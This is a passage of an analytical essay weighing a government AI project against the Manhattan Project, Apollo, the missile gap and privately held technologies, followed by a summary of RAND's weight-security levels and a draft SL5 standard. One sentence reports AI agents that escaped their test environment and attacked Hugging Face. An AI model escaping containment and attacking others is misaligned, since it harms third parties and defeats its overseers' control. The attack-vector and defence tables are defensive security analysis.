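The army took over in 1942 and put Groves in charge that September. The government owned the sites and everything they produced, but hired others to do most of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington state, in return for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Other companies operated the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. This looks much like the joint venture Aschenbrenner expects for AI, except that the wartime companies had no product of their own to give up.

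The United States went from table-top experiments in 1939 to a complete system for producing atomic weapons by late summer 1945, a pace that the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* calls near-miraculous. The paper nevertheless objects to treating the project as a model for applied science in general. Organisation only partly explains the speed. *The atomic bomb* (2026) describes an industrial mobilisation on an unprecedented scale, in a country with unequalled industrial capacity, although the project took only about 0.4% of national output even in its peak year.

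Groves protected the work by compartmentalisation, which meant that each person learned only what their own job required. Most people in the factories did not know they were helping to make a bomb. The rule could be dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, later described how a colleague visited Oak Ridge and found workers handling uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction, because the army had not told them. The army relented after Los Alamos refused to take responsibility for the plant's safety, and Feynman went to explain the physics to the people in charge. An AI project with similar rules might leave the staff who test a model unaware of what it can do.

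Los Alamos was more open because its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists there be able to discuss the whole problem. This openness proved valuable when the laboratory had to change the design of its plutonium bomb. It had planned a gun-type bomb, which would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In April 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium from reactors contained too much plutonium-240, an isotope whose atoms split on their own and would set the bomb off too early. Los Alamos switched to implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides. Theorists, chemists and explosives experts worked through the new design together, and the first test succeeded in July 1945. They probably could not have done this without knowing about each other's work.

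Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British delegation, was one of the theorists who worked on implosion, and he passed the design to the Soviet Union. The laboratory's openness had helped both its research and his spying. A state AI project would face the same trade-off, since the researchers best able to solve its hardest problems would also have the most information worth stealing.

Secrecy also had a political drawback. Truman knew almost nothing about the project until he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust that rivals need to cooperate. Truman's position in 1945 is a fair example, because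 the few people who could brief him had spent years on the project and he could ask hardly anyone outside it.

### What the spies passed on

The project was probably as well guarded as anything in the United States, yet Smithsonian Magazine reports that a Soviet spy ring learned of it before the FBI did. Fuchs was the most valuable source. Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, separately gave Moscow the implosion secret when he was 19. David Greenglass, a machinist there, passed sketches of bomb parts through his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. Because these men did not spy together, Soviet officials could compare their reports and were less likely to be deceived by planted information.

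Compartmentalisation did limit the damage elsewhere, because a spy at one site could not give away what people knew only at another. The nuclear laboratories in Canada also had Soviet spies, among them Alan Nunn May, who stole a sample of uranium-233. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), the technical information from Canada was less valuable because the work there was some distance from the design of the bomb.

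Better vetting might have caught Fuchs, who had been a communist in Germany, but motives like his are hard to screen for. John Earl Haynes, a historian of espionage, told Smithsonian Magazine that some of the spies believed in communism, while others thought nuclear war was less likely if no country had a monopoly on nuclear weapons. The second group would matter more to an AI project, because many people who work on AI worry about any one government or company controlling it. A researcher could share that worry without sympathizing with China.

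The thefts also went unnoticed for years. According to The New York Review of Books, the security agencies got their first lead when American codebreakers deciphered a wartime cable to Moscow containing a report by Fuchs on Los Alamos. They began to suspect him only in the middle of 1949, and the British arrested him in February 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Hall never stood trial.

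The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American plutonium design. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts that in the 1990s retired Soviet intelligence officers said their information had made the bomb possible. Soviet scientists were furious and published the secret record of their work. They admitted that the stolen reports had helped them avoid dead ends, but showed that the reports had left many problems for them to solve. Even with full drawings of an American bomb, a Soviet team would still have needed uranium ore, reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. The Americans had tried to buy up the best ore in the world, so the Soviet Union mined poorer deposits in its own territory and in the parts of Europe it occupied.

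Estimates of the time espionage saved the Soviet Union are fairly close together. *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated one to two years in a 1950 interview reported in *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) mentions estimates of about two years for all the spies together. These are guesses about what would have happened without the spies, but they give an idea of the scale. The first Soviet test came just over four years after the first American one. If espionage saved between six months and two years, the American lead would otherwise have lasted about four and a half to six years, so the spies cut it by about a tenth to a third.

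MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb* notes that weeks before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA's "most probable date" for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, almost four years too late. Even if spying saved the Soviets two years, about half of that error must have come from underestimating their scientists and factories. An American estimate from 1946 was much better, putting the first Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Without the spies, the test would probably have come between early 1950 and the summer of 1951. A government that loses its lead sooner than expected may blame theft when it has underestimated its rival.

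The atomic thefts most resemble the theft of an algorithmic insight in AI. The Soviet Union got excellent instructions but took four years to carry them out because it first had to build an industry. A country that stole an algorithmic insight but lacked chips would have a similar problem. No atomic theft was equivalent to stealing model weights, because no spy could have brought home a finished bomb that anyone could duplicate. The case therefore gives little idea of how much time a country would gain by stealing a finished model. If the country already had the chips to run it, the gain could be far more than two years.

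This affects an argument by Toby Ord, whom Hatz also reviews. Ord thinks that even security as tight as that of Los Alamos would let the key ideas of advanced AI leak out, and that rivals would stay close behind. That would leave little time for safety research just before the first powerful system, so he rejects plans that put off the research until then. Starting early is sensible in any case, but the Soviet Union was four years behind, which is twice the lead that Aschenbrenner hopes to have. Ord's prediction fits a rival that has plenty of chips better than one that would have to build the chip factories first.

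The Manhattan Project suggests that government control would not by itself keep secrets from a determined state. Several people independently gave away the project's central secret. Dean said in 1950 that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb, and that Fuchs "knew all about it". However, German intelligence apparently never penetrated the project, while the Soviet Union, a wartime ally with sympathisers among the scientists, did.

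### Four years of monopoly

After the war, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave control of the bomb to a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over from the army in January 1947. Under the act, the government owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly all the plants that made it, though private companies could still run the plants as contractors. The act also restricted information about nuclear weapons, regardless of who had discovered it. The act created, in peacetime, the most complete state monopoly over a technology that the United States had ever had.

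The act shut out Britain as well, even though British scientists had helped build the bomb. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 to keep cooperating after the war, but hardly anyone in Congress knew. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in October 1952. American secrecy therefore helped turn a joint programme into two national ones. An American AI project that excluded allies might have the same effect, although few allies could afford to match it.

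The United States also tried to put the bomb under international control. The Baruch Plan, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, would have created an international authority with control of nuclear raw materials and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the system was in place. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the plan's failure on growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, also discussed in Hatz's review, argue that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Both explanations are plausible, but perhaps no version would have worked, since Stalin had ordered a full-scale bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

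Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons and which most countries have joined. They argue that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both preferred to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. The United States had offered its plan while it had a monopoly, and its main rival refused and kept working on its own bomb. If they are right, anyone who hopes that the winner of an AI race could offer the loser a fair settlement should expect agreement only after the loser has caught up.

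The monopoly did not bring the United States dominance either. The Federation of American Scientists observed in 1994 that the West was not inclined to exploit its advantage through risky expansion, let alone a preventive war. It could hardly have done so at first, because it had only a handful of bombs in 1946 and faced a huge Soviet army in Europe. Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that superintelligence would be a much larger advantage than a handful of bombs, but that reply depends on his claims about AI, which the atomic monopoly does not support.

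Four years in the lead did not make the United States more cautious about the next weapon either. By 1949 its scientists were debating whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be vastly more powerful. Fuchs had attended a conference on the subject at Los Alamos in 1946, so the Soviet Union might know whatever he had heard. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs confessed in writing, Truman ordered work on the weapon to continue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). The confession's effect on that order is unclear, but the Bulletin says the case definitely influenced Truman's second directive on the hydrogen bomb. In the game-theory models, a theft that narrows the gap makes the leader take more risks. Truman's response in 1950 looks rather like that, though the Soviet test alone might have produced it.

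### How well the comparison fits AI

The Manhattan Project had a single goal, and its members could tell when they had reached it. AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in nearly every industry. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* treats this as the fundamental reason not to base AI policy on nuclear policy. A government could not easily take over only the attempt to build superintelligence, as a defender of the comparison might propose, because developers use the same chips and much the same methods for the rest of AI. Officials would also have no equivalent of the first atomic test by which to judge that the project had succeeded or should stop.

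A September 2026 analysis in Foreign Affairs, which Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне* summarises, argues that inspectors can track and count nuclear materials, whereas people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. This is right about models but less so about chips. The nuclear comparison therefore works better for controlling who can build advanced AI than for keeping it secure once somebody has built it.

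Gibbons approaches security through what the Pentagon calls "surety", which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Armed forces guard the weapons and use technical systems to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by distributing their models as quickly and widely as they can. She also points to a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Unlike Los Alamos, a state AI project would need protection against its own systems as well as against spies.

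Gibbons argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts say, they should have the same level of surety as nuclear weapons, though she doubts this is still possible now that the models have spread so widely. She also finds the nuclear analogy useful in one respect: an American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. She wants oversight and regulation that apply to every company, which falls well short of a national project. However, her argument about accountability could also support a national project if the main worry is that unelected people hold too much power.

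The most important difference between the Manhattan Project and a modern AI project may be who already has the talent and the money. In 1942 many of the physicists worked at universities and no nuclear weapons industry existed, so the government could create one without taking anything away from anyone. A modern project would have to absorb rich companies with shareholders and customers, whose staff could refuse to join. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) sees this political economy as the reason AI is not a rerun of the Manhattan Project, and repeats a colleague's remark that shutting down the original would not have caused a stock market crash. Investors would also fear a government takeover that cut off a company's commercial sales, and a president might delay a takeover for that reason alone.

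The war let Groves take land, censor the press and spend money that most of Congress did not know about. Scientists put up with isolation and secrecy because they were afraid of Hitler. The Foreign Affairs analysis notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn its risks from theory into something politicians must act on. Aschenbrenner expects some shock to do this. The Atomic Energy Act partly supports his case, since Congress kept a state monopoly after the war, but the government already owned that industry.

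Hatz offers the best defence of the comparison. She accepts that AI and nuclear technology differ a great deal but argues that the analogy is still useful, because many of its uses do not depend on the two being alike. Writers can borrow terms for strategic problems from nuclear history and learn from policies that failed. The history also makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, since governments once considered giving up the bomb to an international authority. Even finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is useful. Her argument is a good answer to critics who want to drop the comparison altogether, but it gives much less support to anyone who uses the Manhattan Project to forecast what governments will do, because a forecast does depend on the two cases being alike in relevant ways.

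A single case can show that something is possible or disprove a rule that is supposed to have no exceptions, but it cannot show how often something happens. The Manhattan Project is also remembered because it succeeded. Germany had a state programme, excellent physicists and the same fear of a rival, and its government looked at the cost and decided against a crash effort. Every country that later built a nuclear weapon also did so through a state programme. These cases hardly count as separate tests of what governments do with a technology that companies already sell to millions of customers, because they all involved the same weapon and several of the countries were responding to one another.

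## Apollo, the missile gap and technologies left in private hands

The atomic bomb is the most famous case of a government taking charge of a new technology because it feared a rival, but the United States has other cases to learn from. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and in 1961 their government set out to beat the Soviets to the Moon. Electricity and computing mattered just as much to the armed forces, yet American companies kept most of both. Three questions apply to each case: whether rivalry brought state control, how secret the work was, and whether the government was right about its rival.

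### Apollo

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, and in April 1961 it put the first person in space. Six weeks later President Kennedy announced that the United States would land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. According to NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon*, he felt great pressure to "catch up to and overtake" the Soviet Union, so rivalry helped cause this state project.

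The state chose the goal and paid for everything, but outsiders did most of the work. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* reports that 80 to 90% of NASA's budget in the 1960s went on contracts. By the middle of the decade the programme employed about 377,000 people at companies, universities and research institutes, roughly ten for each of NASA's own civil servants. NASA's leaders saw contracts as almost the only way to use talent that industry and the universities already had. The contracts also gave many people a reason to defend the budget. James Webb, who ran NASA, needed their support because he feared from the start that the sense of crisis would pass before the rockets were ready. In the second half of the decade, Congress did give him less than he asked for.

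A government could hire AI companies in the same way, which would be much easier than merging them. But it would have less power over them than NASA had over its contractors, because NASA was the only buyer for a Moon rocket, while an AI company with millions of customers can turn down a contract it dislikes.

Apollo was a civilian programme with a public deadline, while the Soviet programme was secret. *A secret uncovered* (Siddiqi, 2004) describes the draft decree that ordered a Moon landing by cosmonauts, which Russia declassified only in 2003. Until about 1963 the heads of the Soviet space programme did not believe the Americans were serious, and the government had more urgent uses for the money, including catching up in strategic weapons. News reports about Apollo helped change their minds. The decree dates from August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's announcement, and set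 a landing date of 1967 or 1968 to beat his deadline. The giant N-1 rocket that was to carry the cosmonauts failed in all four launches, and the government cancelled the project in 1974.

Kennedy was right that the Soviet Union led in space in 1961, but it was not yet trying to land anyone on the Moon, and Apollo gave it a reason to try. The Manhattan Project had also been a race without an active rival for part of its course, because the Americans kept going after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb.

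American intelligence could not tell whether the Soviet Union was racing to land people on the Moon. *Soviet Intentions Concerning Manned Lunar Landing, 25 April 1963*, a memorandum published on the website The Black Vault, put the chances that the Soviet Union would compete for a landing at "better than even". After losing the race, Soviet officials claimed they had never planned a landing. Much of the Western press believed them for nearly 20 years, according to The Space Review's *The Moon in the crosshairs*.

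Kennedy also tried to end the race. On 20 September 1963 he proposed to the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together, and asked why the first flight should be "a matter of national competition" (quoted by the JFK Library). *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, called the speech "very good" and "conciliatory". Scientific American's *The Forgotten JFK Proposal* says that Kennedy was having second thoughts about Apollo because of its rising cost and doubtful scientific value. But in October Premier Khrushchev declined the offer and said he had no plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon, according to Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev no plans to put Soviet astronaut on moon*. Kennedy died in November, and Webb sometimes defended Apollo afterwards as a tribute to him.

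When Kennedy made his offer, the Soviet Union still had no approved landing programme to give up. Khrushchev approved one ten months later. Nobody can know whether a joint flight would have worked, but the case counts somewhat against Aschenbrenner's pessimism about cooperation, since the country that had declared the race offered to cooperate. It also suggests that cooperation is hard to arrange with a rival that denies it is competing.

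In the Lawfare article *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue that Apollo is the better model for AGI. Chessen is a former diplomat who works at RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They reject the view that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that gives its owner a decisive advantage simply by existing. They expect it to be useful in countless fields, and think the country that applies it most widely will gain the most. A secret military project would, they argue, make people distrust AI and slow its spread. They cite American nuclear power, which lost the public's trust partly because people associated it with the bomb, although by their count it has killed only 11 people in 70 years. They also doubt that the United States would win a race to build power stations and data centres, which is the kind of work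 China does best.

Chessen and Martell's programme would teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, and pay for research that companies neglect, along with safety work, shared data and new power plants. Most of this has little to do with Apollo, whose goal was as narrow as the Manhattan Project's. The agricultural extension offices they also mention, whose local advisers helped American farmers take up new methods, are a closer match.

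They also hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific project would avoid a militarised race with China. Siddiqi's evidence makes that doubtful, because a public civilian programme did provoke a Soviet one. The Moon race did little harm because a landing threatened nobody, and describing superintelligence as peaceful cannot make it as harmless as that. Their case therefore depends on the premise that AGI will not be a decisive weapon. If they are wrong, an open programme would help China to build that weapon too. They do not want complete openness, however, since they think the most expensive models will need protection from theft.

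### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. By December, American intelligence agencies thought the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. The Air Force expected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and the CIA expected 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*.

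The agencies had little evidence, because the Soviet Union hid its missile industry well and American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, recounts how Soviet boasts influenced the estimates. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that his factories were mass-producing ICBMs, and by June a CIA paper was treating this as fact. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev said what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

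Analysts also had real evidence, which misled them. They could see the Soviet Union repeatedly testing its first ICBM, the SS-6, and reasonably inferred that it would build a lot of them. But the SS-6 was enormous and its fuel could not stay in the rocket for long, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better missile. The tests gave no sign of that decision. Parkinson and Potter compare the estimate that the agencies completed in early 1960 with what later analysis found:

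| Date | Actual launchers | Launchers most agencies projected | Launchers the Air Force projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies' projection for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. By then the CIA had good reasons for doubt. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet tests by July 1959, but there had been only 15 by August, so the panel concluded that the Soviets were not running a crash programme. CIA analysts also calculated that a force of the projected size could need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find any sign of them. A working group then examined about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only the test range.

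The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence. More failed searches could not refute this, and Groves had given much the same reason for not ruling out a German bomb. A government that treats a lack of evidence as proof of concealment will find it very hard to discover that its rival is not racing.

High estimates also suited the Air Force, which had an institutional interest in a large Soviet threat, and the Democrats, who could use one against President Eisenhower's Republican administration. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and Day's *Of myths and missiles* rejects the common story that nobody told Kennedy the truth until he took office. But self-interest doesn't explain everything, since several of the outside experts who called the Soviet pace "deliberate" worked for defence companies, which might have profited from more alarm.

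The estimates also confused how many missiles the Soviet Union could build with how many it probably would build. According to the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, officials reported the theoretical maximum until January 1960 and then switched to the probable number. This was an improvement, but senators who had heard the earlier, frightening numbers found it suspicious and questioned the head of the CIA about it until early evening.

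Better evidence soon arrived, although the U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down on its way to photograph suspected missile sites. In August an American satellite returned its first usable photographs of Soviet territory. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, told them that the missile gap was a hoax. Satellite photographs from June and July 1961 showed two ICBM complexes and none in many other suspected areas.

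That September the agencies reduced their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department has since published. Even this was probably too high, and the Air Force still believed there were about 50. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, and the true figure was 91. Photographs had made them much better at both measuring the programme and predicting its growth. The same estimate confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them in range of Europe, so American allies faced a much larger missile force than the United States did.

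The United States built its own missiles without waiting for better evidence. Its first ICBM, the Atlas D, was operational in September 1959, about four months before the first Soviet one. The Arms Control Association says that the United States never had fewer ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the years of the supposed gap. The navy was also developing Polaris, a missile for submarines. Wohlstetter (1974), a critic of the idea that the United States always exaggerated Soviet strength, points out that American spending on strategic forces stayed high from 1956 to 1961 and then fell. Since this high spending began before Sputnik, the missile gap can't have been its only cause. Rivalry also brought little new state control, since missiles were a government programme from the beginning, with private companies building them under contract.

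Wohlstetter also argues that Americans later underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and did so for far longer than they had overestimated. So the missile gap doesn't show that fears of a rival are always exaggerated, but it is a reason to ask what evidence supports claims about China's AI aims and who gains from them. Satellites are unlikely to settle an argument about AI as neatly as they settled the missile gap, because they can't show how capable a model is.

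### Electricity, computing and other private technologies

Electricity and computing were both strategically important, but neither led to a Manhattan Project. Tank factories need electricity and modern air forces need computers, yet in the United States private companies developed and sold most of this technology, and the armed forces bought it. The government was also an important source of research money for computing and the internet, but it let companies build the industry and sell to anyone.

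The government could leave these industries alone because it could keep its secrets later in the supply chain. A stealth bomber needs jet engines and electricity, but a rival that has both still cannot build the bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. The government guards those and leaves the power stations to private owners. It oversees an unusually large part of the supply chain for nuclear weapons.

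Critics of Aschenbrenner's forecast think AI could follow the same pattern. They compare a general model to electricity, a raw material that becomes militarily useful only when someone combines it with secret data, special tools and weapons, all of which the armed forces already know how to guard. Aschenbrenner's essay gives this view some support. It reports that in 2024 GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of real programming problems by itself, but 14 to 23% when another company's software let it work in steps and use tools. That company did not need to own the model to sell a valuable product. However, Aschenbrenner expects developers to build such abilities into the models.

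His best reply is that electricity spread over decades, so a country two years behind lost little, whereas he thinks a two-year lead in AI could win a war. A highly capable model might also work out the last steps itself, including the weapon designs that a rival lacks, which would make it useless to guard only those steps. A thief can also copy a model, which isn't possible with a power station. These differences are real, but the first two depend on an intelligence explosion that nobody has yet observed. If AI improves more gradually, electricity remains a good comparison.

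A state project could also be too slow. The Manhattan Project came under army control three years after Einstein's letter, and Apollo took eight years to reach the Moon. A government that noticed the danger only months before superintelligence would have no time for anything similar, though it could take legal control quickly. President Wilson announced on 26 December 1917 that he was nationalising the railways and ordered his secretary of war to take possession two days later, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*.

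The American government has taken over other private companies besides the railways. It took over the telephone system for a year from July 1918. A longer list in Jacobin, taken from the Democracy Collaborative's *A History of Nationalization in the United States*, includes arms manufacturers in the First World War, hundreds of companies during and after the Second, and steel mills during the Korean War. War between great powers clearly makes takeovers more likely. But Wilson took the railways because they could not cope with wartime traffic, and nobody was worried about foreign spies stealing their secrets. A government might similarly seize AI companies because it was short of computing power in a war, without any thought of a race to superintelligence.

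Other countries have been much more willing to own such industries. Almost every government except the American one owned its country's telephone system. Between 1860 and 1910, states in about 20 countries nationalised more than 50,000 miles of railway, around a tenth of all the track built worldwide by 1910. Private ownership of strategic technology is therefore largely American, and American examples are weak evidence of what China would do.

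### Choosing the precedent

People who expect a state AI project tend to cite the Manhattan Project, while doubters tend to cite electricity and the missile gap. A commentary in War on the Rocks also uses the missile gap to dispute claims that the United States now has a dangerous gap in regional nuclear weapons. All of these arguments risk selection bias, because the cases may have been chosen for how they turned out. The Democracy Collaborative's history of American takeovers has the same limitation. It has no matching list of strategic industries that the government left alone, so readers can't use it to calculate how often takeovers happen.

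Forecasts of the government's role in AI depend on the reference class, meaning the past cases treated as similar. Comparing AI with atomic bombs and ICBMs, which were weapons from the start, suggests that governments will direct its development, while comparing it with electricity and computing suggests that the American government will mostly buy it. AI fits both groups, because companies sell it for ordinary work and some people expect it to become the most powerful weapon ever made. Choosing between them therefore requires a judgment about whether AI will be decisive, which is the point in dispute.

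A forecaster can at least separate the question of whether leaders will come to see AI as a decisive weapon from the question of whether a state project would follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state project follows 90% of the time if leaders see AI that way and 10% of the time if they don't. If there is a 30% chance that they will, the chance of a state project is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 34%. If there is a 70% chance, it is 66%. The result depends heavily on what leaders will believe, and precedents are a poor guide to that. Leaders may also act on a false belief, as the missile gap showed.

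Even a careful list of cases would contain errors. A list compiled in 1980 would probably have included the claim that Apollo did not provoke a Soviet Moon programme, because the Soviet Union was still denying that it had one. Governments also have reasons to hide failed projects, so successful ones are easier to find. Like the nuclear programmes, these cases are not independent, since Sputnik contributed to both the missile gap and Apollo.

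There seems to be no systematic study of how often rivalry has led states to take control of strategic technologies. The closest is an Oxford thesis, *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, which treats AI as a strategically important general-purpose technology and argues that such technologies follow a distinct pattern of politics among the state, companies and researchers. The thesis models how control shifts but does not count cases. A usable rate would require choosing technologies by how important they looked at the time, before checking who ended up controlling them, and including countries other than the United States.

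## What it takes to keep a frontier model from a state attacker

Aschenbrenner's most practical reason for a state project is that private companies cannot keep their secrets from a determined government. The atomic spies are a poor guide to the theft of model weights, but security engineers can list what an attacker might try and work out what a developer would need to stop it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) does this, sorting attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defences into five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5).

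### How RAND built its scale

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, six came from the security industry, and the rest were independent AI experts and specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published accounts of break-ins to list attack vectors, the ways a thief could reach the weights or get closer to them. They included an attack if they found evidence that somebody had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

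The experts then scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue in person. The final scores are rough summaries of opinion rather than averages. RAND generally assigned each defence to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop, then adjusted the levels using the experts' advice.

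Each score is for a single operation against an ordinary technology company with basic security, but a state can try more than once. If each attempt hypothetically had a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success. RAND's second-strongest class of attacker includes countries that can run such operations more than 100 times a year.

The evidence is weakest on the most capable attackers. The experts mostly agreed about amateurs and criminals, but some thought the SL3 defences would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Many of the national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they know of never become public. If so, a list of publicly known attacks understates the danger, but outsiders cannot check by how much.

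### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

RAND's list contains 38 attacks in nine categories.

| Category | Attacks | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Uses software flaws to run commands on the developer's machines |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Tricks staff, cracks passwords or extends access already gained |
| Weak access control | 4 | Exploits flaws or hidden back doors in the system that decides who gets in |
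| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | Finds a less protected copy of the weights, a configuration mistake or another way to log in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Targets machine-learning software or copies a model through its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaches isolated networks, taps lines or picks up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | 7 | Ranges from planting a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover |
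| Supply chain | 3 | Goes through the makers of equipment, code or services that the developer uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes or threatens staff, or gets an agent hired |

Many of these attacks are ordinary. The criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into systems between 2015 and 2018 through flaws known since 2010 to 2012. The breach of the password manager LastPass started with out-of-date media software on an employee's personal computer. But eight of the attacks are realistic only for the top two classes of attacker, so a company that has only dealt with criminals may have no defence against those eight.

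Strong protection in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer that guards its main servers well can still have the weights stolen from a forgotten copy. No company can be expected to resist a military attack alone. RAND mostly assumes that the thief is a foreign government acting in secret, and warns that security would be much harder for a company in a country whose intelligence services target organisations within its borders.

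### What each level adds

Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of all copies, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
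| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Restricted software for using the weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights while in use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage cut off from all outside networks, highly trusted suppliers only, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

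RAND hedges its claim for the top level. An SL5 system is one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these operations.

A developer needs more layers of defence against top states, which may know about unpublished flaws, because it has to expect some of its defences to fail. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through any one layer, it would get through two independent layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time and eight about 0.4% of the time. These figures hold only if the layers are independent, which they aren't if an attacker can get through all eight by bribing one administrator who holds the keys.

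Model weights take up terabytes of storage, so limiting how fast data can leave a building slows their theft. A two-terabyte file could be copied out in about half an hour at one gigabyte a second, but it would take 23 days at one megabyte a second, which gives guards time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits would be extremely useful and cause little inconvenience, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

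RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the necessary products did not exist, including specialised hardware that would run a model without exposing its weights. Companies also have trouble finding chip and software suppliers they can trust to withstand a foreign intelligence service. And if most state attacks are secret, a company without access to classified information can't know everything it has to defend against. These are good reasons for a government to provide expertise, vetting and intelligence, but they don't require it to own the company or choose what the company builds.

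### A draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and strategists, is trying to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the first draft, and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The group wants AI companies to be capable of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and of switching to it within six months of deciding to. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, but this does not commit either company to adopting the standard.

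The draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. The attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation, using infrastructure and access its government has developed over decades.

The network requirements would change a lab the most. The developer would train and run its protected models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within that network, the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and signed code could run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending out the weights even if the other defences failed. Staff would have to use encrypted drives for any transfer above the limit. The limit might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, since the sites would normally exchange large updates constantly.

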